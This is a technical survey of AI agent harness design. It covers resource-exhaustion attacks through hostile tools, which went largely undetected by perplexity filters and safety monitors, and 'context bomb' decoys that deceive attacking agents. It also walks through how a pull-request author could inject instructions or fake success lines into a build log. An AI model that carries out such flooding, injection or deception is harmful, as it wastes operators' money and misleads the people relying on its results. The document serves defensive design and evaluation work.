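The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 658 times, comes from Mistral Large on BFCL. The median of the 12 results is about 244 times. Mistral Large wrote fewer tokens in that test than any other model in the table, but its multiple is the highest because it normally wrote only 87. The token counts are therefore a better guide to the damage than the multiples.

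These figures include only the tokens the model wrote. An agent that writes six calls of 10,000 tokens each and then answers also rereads its earlier calls at each step, for a total of 210,000 tokens.

The agent made the extra calls and still gave a correct answer in 76% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the attack, it succeeded in 84% to 100%. Energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold, and other work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed, so an attack on one user of a shared server can slow the others.

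Most of the defenses that Zhou and colleagues tested failed to detect the attack. The malicious messages scored within the normal range on a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Self-monitoring by the models and two separate safety models each flagged less than 3% of attacks. The safety models are designed to detect dangerous content, which these messages don't contain. The researchers did not test a monitor designed to detect wasteful behavior.

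The experiments used a simulator, and the attacker controlled a whole tool, which is more than the owner of a web page can do. Dong and colleagues tested a similar attack in a full OpenClaw installation with three commercial models. The increases were much smaller, with attacks using 2.7 to 16.4 times the normal input. The largest figure may be overstated because it compares the attack with typical requests. One successful Gemini 2.5 Pro run used 8.9 times as much input as a matched normal run.

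OpenClaw's prompts are already long, so the same waste produces a smaller multiple, which partly explains the difference. The models also wrote scripts to generate the useless text instead of writing it all themselves. Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens in its most expensive test, and most of the cost came from rereading the history.

### Why a cap on each response is not enough

Zhou and colleagues limited every model response to 16,384 tokens, and the attack still worked. Under a per-response limit, the total number of tokens allowed grows with the number of responses. Six responses can contain up to 98,304 tokens, more than any average in the table.

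Caps on tool outputs have the same weakness. Claude Code limits MCP tool outputs to 25,000 tokens by default. A tool that returned that much at every step of the 30-step job would add 10.9 million input tokens, four times as much as the single 100,000-token output. The history would reach 725,000 tokens by the last call, so this could happen only in a very large window or with a harness that compacts late. Total input can't exceed the number of calls multiplied by the longest prompt allowed, so an operator needs to limit both.

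*Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of how retained tool outputs add to later bills, recommends limiting these outputs before they enter the prompt. Safeguards visible in the code were uncommon in the existing software it surveyed. The researchers reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, who closed the report and replied that the host application should limit what returns to the model. In an agent, the host application is the harness.

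### Context bombs

Defenders can also try to waste an attacker's money. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes trapping hostile agents in loops and exploiting their limited memory. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, October 2026) reports that such traps cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

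Both figures come from Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a study by a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders. Tracebit ran 773 simulated attacks on Amazon cloud accounts using seven models, with about ten runs for each model and condition. It tested nine kinds of trap separately and together, including a fake security report, encrypted files that take a long time to crack and a slow recovery service.

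| Measure | Without traps | With traps |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed per run, all nine traps | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that completed an objective, all nine traps | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Model cost per completed objective, all nine traps, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |
| Runs that completed an objective, fake report only, four models | 39 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The average number of objectives completed, such as gaining access to protected data, fell by 91%. The share of runs that completed at least one objective fell by 81%. Total spending per completed objective rose 23-fold, but this figure rises when agents achieve less, even if they spend the same amount. Average spending per run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model.

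Most of the effect appears to come from deceptive content. The fake report labeled real targets as decoys, and some agents acted on this and stopped early. In four models, all nine traps together prevented every attack from succeeding, and the fake report alone prevented almost as many.

The other three models were harder to stop. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still completed an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Anthropic's Opus in 3 and GLM in 2. Some traps only delayed the models. The encrypted files increased GLM's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still reached one in all ten runs.

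One trap was closer to flooding. Tracebit's fuller page on the same study, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, describes a run in which an effectively endless service returned 825 pages repeating the same six fragments. The agent recognized what was happening. To measure how much the volume of text contributed, Tracebit would need to compare the service's output with an equal amount of harmless text.

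The original context bombs, described in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a July study of five models, relied even less on volume. They were short strings that made a model refuse to continue. The share of attacks that gained full control of the account fell from 57% to 5%. Long histories weakened this defense too, since strings that worked in a short prompt mostly failed once the agent had accumulated tens of thousands of tokens. Neither study measures how well overflow itself would stop an attacker, because Tracebit discarded runs in which the context overflowed and the October study excluded technical failures.

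### Budgets and legitimate long jobs

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, classifies these attacks as unbounded consumption. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (runs of the model). Its examples include floods of inputs of varying length, repeated inputs that exceed the context window, and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. The category also covers copying a model through repeated queries, which has little to do with length.

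OWASP mainly describes attackers who send requests themselves. When the flood comes from a tool, a legitimate user's agent sends the requests, so a per-user quota restricts the victim without identifying the source. OWASP's advice to set timeouts and limit total actions fits this case better.

A per-call budget protects against one huge prompt or response, but not against a chain of smaller ones. It restricts legitimate work only moderately, because the agent can often write a long report or file in several parts. However, it may prevent an agent from comparing two long contracts in one prompt.

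A budget for the whole task, in tokens, money or calls, limits the total. But Zhou and colleagues found that most models remained vulnerable under such limits, because the attack used up whatever the budget allowed. It is also difficult to choose the amount. Willison's session produced 148,000 output tokens, far more than any of the attack averages in the table, so a fixed budget large enough for that session would also have let a typical attack finish.

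Budgets should therefore depend on the type of job. A request that normally takes a few hundred tokens needs a smaller budget than an hour of programming. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend comparing an agent's behavior with what is normal for the task.

A tight task budget can also make the agent easier to stop. In the 30-step example, an operator might allow 4 million input tokens, three times the normal total. One output of 100,000 tokens at step 3 would exhaust that budget on the last call, after the agent had done nearly all the work. The harness can limit the loss by saving the agent's progress and asking the user whether to continue, but an unattended job would then have to wait for a reply.

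If each tool has its own token budget, the harness can disable a tool that exceeds its budget and let the rest of the job continue. The count should include what the model writes in its calls to the tool, since that was the main expense in Zhou and colleagues' attack. It should also include the tool's output each time the model rereads it. Otherwise, the output in the 30-step example would count as 100,000 tokens instead of 2.7 million.

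Tool budgets can also interrupt legitimate work. A coding agent may run shell commands hundreds of times in one job, so the shell needs a much larger allowance than a tool that looks up exchange rates. An attacker who controls several tools could spread the waste among them, so the operator still needs a limit on the whole task.

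## Setting output limits without losing needed information

Cost budgets limit how much text a tool can add over a whole task. A cap on each output also determines which text the model reads. Lowering the cap gives an attacker less room to flood the prompt but hides more evidence from the model.

In the earlier example, a 200,000-token window left an effective budget of 169,000 tokens. One output can fill 3% of that budget under a 5,000-token cap, 15% under a 25,000-token cap and 30% under a 50,000-token cap. If a tool returns 50,000 tokens, the 5,000-token cap hides 90% of the output, the 25,000-token cap hides half, and the 50,000-token cap hides nothing.

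No practical cap stops prompt injection, because a harmful instruction can be short. The 100-token injection in the support-ticket example would fit within LangChain's 500-character limit. A cap removes an injection only if the injection is in the part that the harness cuts, and an attacker who knows the truncation rule can place it elsewhere.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding harnesses and identified ten security mechanisms, including network isolation, path restrictions and prompt-injection filtering. Output limits are not among the ten, and the benchmark doesn't test them, but its method would suit them. The researchers ran attacks with a mechanism on and off, and scored the attack and the legitimate task separately. An operator choosing an output limit needs the same two measurements, because a mechanism that blocks attacks can also make legitimate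 tasks fail. Network isolation, for example, reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8% but lowered task success by 24.5 percentage points.

### Shortening text before the question arrives

A harness usually shortens an output as soon as the tool returns it, before anyone knows which details the agent will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limits how well any shortening method can do.

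Their model is a game with three stages. First, an adversary fixes the items of information in the history. The harness then writes a shortened version of at most B bits. A question arrives only after that, and the language model must answer it from the shortened version alone.

Mathematicians already study this situation as one-way communication. One person holds some data and sends a single message to another, who has a question about the data but can't send it back. The main theorem states that the two problems have the same solution:

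smallest budget B with error at most ε = shortest one-way message with error at most ε

Known lower bounds on such messages therefore apply to every summary, however capable the model that writes it.

Suppose a log covers eight tests, any of which may have failed. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of failures. Shortening the log to seven bits leaves only 128 possible versions, so at least two sets of failures must produce the same one. If someone later asks about a test on which those sets differ, the model will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Eight bits, one for each test, would avoid the error.

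A method that can only keep or delete existing items may need more room than one that can write a summary. If each of eight tests has a three-bit name, keeping the names of the failed tests could require 24 bits, because all eight might fail. Tirmazi and colleagues show that, in general, a summary can answer this kind of question with n bits where selection needs n log₂ n.

They also consider an agent that lists the packages a program depends on and must later check them against a list of packages with known security flaws. To guarantee correct answers, a summary of the dependencies has to preserve the exact set, since the later list could name any package. For N dependencies out of U possible packages, that takes at least N log₂(U ÷ N) bits. With 1,024 dependencies and about a million possible packages, the minimum is 10,240 bits, half of what storing each dependency as a 20-bit number would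 take.

A deployed summarizer may do far worse than the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether particular items were in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size made far fewer errors. Bloom filters are a standard data structure that records a set compactly but sometimes reports an item that isn't there. The usual formula for the filter's size in bits, 1.44 × N × log₂(1 ÷ ε), gives about 18 kilobytes for 15,000 items (N) and a 1% false-positive rate (ε). A harness could store the filter outside the prompt and use ordinary software to check whether an item is in the set.

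The theorem covers a single compaction, and it doesn't apply when an attacker sees the shortened version before choosing the question. It also assumes the model can't go back to the original. The researchers argue that summarizing the stored history again for every question would be too expensive and slow, at about $13 and 26 minutes for a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session. But an agent can search a stored copy for one name after the question arrives, which avoids most of that expense and delay.

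### Caps, pages and filters at the source

A fixed cap is the simplest method and needs no extra model call, but the agent can recover the missing text only by running the tool again.

A single output cap rarely suits every tool, because some are easy to rerun and others can't be rerun. *TRACER* (2026) trains a policy to choose how much of each tool's output to retain. The policy learned to keep more of database results, whose numbers are hard to replace, than of date lookups, which the agent can easily repeat. Web pages need particular care because their owners can change them before the agent reads them again.

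With paging, the tool returns one part of the output and a way to request the next. The agent can still retrieve all of the output, but Petrova and colleagues found no agent that requested a second part. Each additional page also requires another model call, which processes the history again. If the output is a list, an outsider who can add items near the top can push others onto a page that the agent never requests.

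Filtering at the source reduces the output before it reaches the harness, because the tool returns only the records or lines that match the agent's request. In one comparison in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), a broad keyword search matched unrelated data and hit the output cap at 40,154 characters, while a narrower search returned 1,514 characters and was not truncated.

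Tools designed to return short outputs can make a cap almost irrelevant. Kumar and Pandey point out that the coding agent SWE-agent allows 100,000 characters per output, about a hundred times the length of a typical output. Its tools show one region of a file or run one test, so most outputs are a few hundred tokens long and the cap affects only the rare, extremely long ones.

A filter can still hide something its author didn't expect to matter. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a code-search service for agents that look for software vulnerabilities. The service marks which ranges are missing when it shortens a result, and it keeps related conditions together so that the cut can't silently remove one of several alternatives. An outsider can also gain some control over what the model reads by wording text to match or avoid the filter.

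### Summaries and separate readers

A summary can combine facts from the whole output, which truncation can't do. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, the documentation for an add-on to an agent-building library, lists summarization as one of three methods. When an output passes a size threshold, the harness sends it to a model, by default the same one that runs the agent, and puts only the summary in the history. The extra call costs money, and the summary, like a summary of the history, can lose details or carry an injection.

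The standard prompt template requires the tool's name and its output. Unless the operator adds the agent's current question, the summarizer has to predict which details will matter, as in Tirmazi and colleagues' game.

In *SuffiCE*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to better judge what to keep in a summary. They rewarded a summary if it left the model's next few actions about as likely as they had been with the full history. In three simulated environments, this improved results by 2.6 to 7.3 percentage points over similar training without the reward. A model trained this way might still omit a fact that matters only much later, such as a standing rule that none of the next few actions would break.

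The harness can give a separate reader model the full output and a specific question, then pass only the answer to the main model. Because the reader has the question from the start, it can look for the relevant passage. The full text never enters the main model's history, so it can't dilute the rules there or add to the cost of later calls.

The reader still reads all of the text, so an injection could make it give a false answer or pass on the injected instruction. The harness can limit the damage by giving the reader no tools and accepting only a short answer in a fixed form, such as a test name and a line number. Software can then check that the line exists, but not whether the reader missed a more important one.

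### Dropping old outputs

With masking, the harness replaces each tool output beyond a certain age with a short placeholder, but keeps newer outputs, the agent's reasoning and its record of what it did. Unlike a summary, masking leaves the user's messages unchanged, so any rules in them stay in the context. A rule that the agent read in a policy file is removed once it is old enough, because the file's contents arrived as a tool output.

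Masking older outputs does little against a sudden flood. If the harness keeps the ten newest outputs in full and caps each at 25,000 tokens, they can total 250,000 tokens and overflow a 200,000-token window. Masking also invalidates the provider's cache, as does any deletion from the middle of the history.

Most tool output seems to lose its value quickly. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in benchmark sessions later used only 27% of the tokens that tools returned, and never used 36% of the outputs at all. The researchers counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or number. That count misses lines that mattered without being mentioned, such as a page of passing tests that convinced the agent to move on. It also relies on hindsight, whereas a harness must decide what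 to remove before it is clear what the agent will use.

### Spilling with a preview and search

*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) writes the rule for spilling as a formula, where y is the tool output and B the display limit:

view(y) = y, if y is no longer than B

view(y) = beginning of y + notice + end of y, otherwise

The notice gives the full size and the location of the saved file. The agent can then search the file, extract certain fields or combine it with other data.

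Pydantic's version works this way by default for outputs of 10,000 characters or more:

1. The harness saves the output and gives the model a preview and an identifier. For structured data, it adds a one-line description of the layout.
2. The model can call a read-back tool with that identifier. It chooses a starting line and a number of lines, reads from the end, or searches for a piece of text.
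3. The tool limits both the number of lines and the total amount of text that it returns in one call.
4. If the harness can't save the output, it truncates it instead.

The search accepts only literal text because a more flexible pattern language would let the model, whether or not an injection had influenced it, supply a pattern that kept the host computer busy indefinitely. The limits in step 3 apply to each call separately, so an agent can still fill its prompt by reading one part after another.

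Pydantic doesn't shorten tool errors, so that the model can read the whole message and recover, but this means an outsider who can influence an error message may get a long text past the limit. Pydantic also saves structured data as a single line by default, which makes paging by line useless because the first page holds everything. A setting that puts each record on its own line fixes this.

Saved text is as untrustworthy as it was when the tool returned it. Pydantic's security measures control who can open the files and stop anyone from using a forged identifier to open other files on the computer, but they don't check what the files contain. By default, the library keeps the files forever so that a later agent or session can read them. An injection that the preview left out could reach a different agent weeks later. The harness should store the source with the text, label each excerpt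 as untrusted when the model reads it, and run the security filter on the excerpt as well as the preview.

An agent may also read the wrong file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* tested this with 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. Either the simulator's report appeared in the prompt, or the agent received a table of contents and had to open the report. When given the table of contents, three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of attempts. They usually answered from a smaller file they had created, which held the same results with more digits. They often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and so chose the wrong option.

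When the researchers replayed the same simulations for GPT-5.2 and changed only how it received the report, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 61.8%. Telling the agent to round correctly didn't help. When told to answer from the report, GPT-5.2 opened it every time and returned to roughly its original accuracy. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no measurable net loss from the table of contents. The loss may be smaller in other work because these questions were unusually sensitive to the last digit, but the fix adds only one sentence to the prompt.

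Sometimes the model doesn't need to read the output. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets an agent pass the identifier of a saved output to the next tool. In one task, a tool returned 2,097,152 numbers describing a molecule, which would have taken about 20 million tokens. The agent completed that task with 1,234 tokens on average, while the ordinary method failed. In a second task that both methods could complete, identifiers reduced the average from 6,411 tokens to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. The method works only when another tool can process the data. It keeps an injection in the raw data away from the main model, though the second tool might copy the injection into its own result.

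### Task success and cost under different limits

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summaries on 500 programming tasks. Tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn in their early tests, so removing them could save a lot. The masking version kept the outputs from the last ten turns. The summary version condensed 21 turns at a time and also left the last ten intact. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

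| Model | Full history | Old outputs masked | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

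Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five cases, and summaries had no consistent advantage over it. The researchers write that neither method significantly reduced the share of tasks solved, but they mark both declines for Gemini with reasoning as statistically significant. That model's share fell by four percentage points with masking and nine with summaries. All the models date from 2025, so operators should repeat the comparison on the model they use.

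How much a harness gains from trimming depends on how full the window gets. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a gentler form of masking. Once the prompt reached half the window, the harness kept the four newest tool outputs whole and shortened the rest, more severely the older they were. In one session it reduced a 26,684-character output to 512 characters, while the full text stayed in storage. The table shows how many of 169 programming tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved:

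| Context window | Full history | Older outputs shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The gain in the smallest window came partly from letting the agent work longer, because with the full history the harness stopped when the window was full. With shortening, the agent read more than twice as many tokens in total, and input tokens per solved task rose from about 0.88 million to 1.12 million. The same version of the harness also detected repeated failures and prompted the model to try something else, and Lewis did not separate the effect of this change from that of shortening.

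*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports the same explanation. Across four models, five ways of managing the history helped more as the context window shrank, mostly because they kept the agent from running out of space. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that saving outputs over 8,000 characters to files extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the window overflowed. The agent may not have solved more tasks in these longer sessions.

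None of these comparisons included an attacker. They show that an operator can often remove old tool output with little harm to ordinary work, but not which limit best protects an agent from deliberate flooding.

### A truncation test that couldn't give an answer

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tried to measure the effect of a cap directly by comparing limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes per tool output on 12 programming tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An August 2026 version reported that costs had barely changed and concluded that truncation did not explain the cost differences between harnesses. In September, Arjmandi withdrew that conclusion and called the test inconclusive.

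The main problem was that nobody could tell whether the lower cap had ever shortened a tool output, because the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each one. If every output was under 30,000 bytes, both groups received identical text and the experiment could not measure the cap's effect. Arjmandi checked 7,989 logged outputs, and none was longer than 2,000 characters.

The test was also too small to show whether cost went up or down. For Claude, the results were compatible with anything from a 19% saving to a 6% increase, and for GPT-5.5 with anything from a 20% saving to a 53% increase. The two groups ran on different days, with different numbers of tasks in parallel. An accounting error also distorted one of the measures that seemed to show no change.

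A sound experiment comparing two output caps must record the original length of every tool output and whether the cap shortened it. Before paying for any model calls, an operator can run saved outputs through both caps and count how many results differ. For a security test, the log should also show whether truncation removed evidence the task required and whether the agent recovered it.

The experiment also needs repeated runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. On their 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. A single run on 12 tasks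 could reveal only a very large effect.

### A 60,000-line build log under three policies

A hypothetical agent decides whether to accept a stranger's pull request by building the program and running the tests, which produces a 60,000-line log. At 80 characters per line, the log has 4.8 million characters, or about 1.2 million tokens, too many even for a million-token window. Line 300 warns that the build downloaded a package from an unofficial server. Line 31,400 reports the only failing test, and the last lines give the totals. The stranger's code can print to the log while the tests run.

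The first policy keeps the first and last 15,000 characters of the log and discards the rest. The second saves the whole log, shows the first and last 1,000 characters, and offers a search that returns up to 100 lines at a time. The third has the test program return only the totals and, for each failure, the test's name and 20 surrounding lines. This policy keeps no copy of the log.

| | Fixed cap | Spilling and search | Filtering at the source |
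|---|---|---|---|
| First view | About 375 lines, 7,500 tokens | About 25 lines, 500 tokens | About 30 lines, 600 tokens |
| Failing test, line 31,400 | Hidden | Available by searching | In view |
| Package warning, line 300 | Hidden | Available by searching | Missing |
| What the agent can recover | Nothing, unless it repeats the build | The whole log | Nothing, unless it repeats the build |
| What the stranger can influence | The last lines, and so the visible outcome | The preview and the search results | The lines around a failure |

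Under the fixed cap, the model receives 0.6% of the log. If the stranger's code prints about 190 lines after the real totals, they replace all the genuine output at the end, and the model may read a success report written by the stranger. The capped output also uses the most tokens. If 27 later calls reread it, it adds about 200,000 input tokens, compared with 16,000 for the filtered result.

Spilling makes both important lines available, but the agent has to look for them. Searching for "failed" is a more obvious step than searching for unofficial servers, which the agent may not think to do. The stranger can also push the real failure out of the first batch of results by printing "failed" more than 100 times before line 31,400, so the search tool should report the total number of matches. Any line it returns may contain an injection, because the stranger wrote part of the log.

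Filtering shows the failing test immediately, and extra printed lines don't hide it as long as the test program keeps its results separate from the printed text. But the stranger can still place an instruction in the 20 lines around a failure. The filter also drops the warning about the package, because its author considered only tests.

The harness can combine the last two policies by returning the filtered result first and saving the full log for searches. It can also run a fixed set of searches itself, including one for package sources, so that finding line 300 doesn't depend on the model. The decision to merge should rest on something more reliable than the log, such as the build program's exit code, a number that reports failure and that other software can check. If the stranger's code can't alter that number, the harness can refuse to merge a failed build regardless of what the model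 read.
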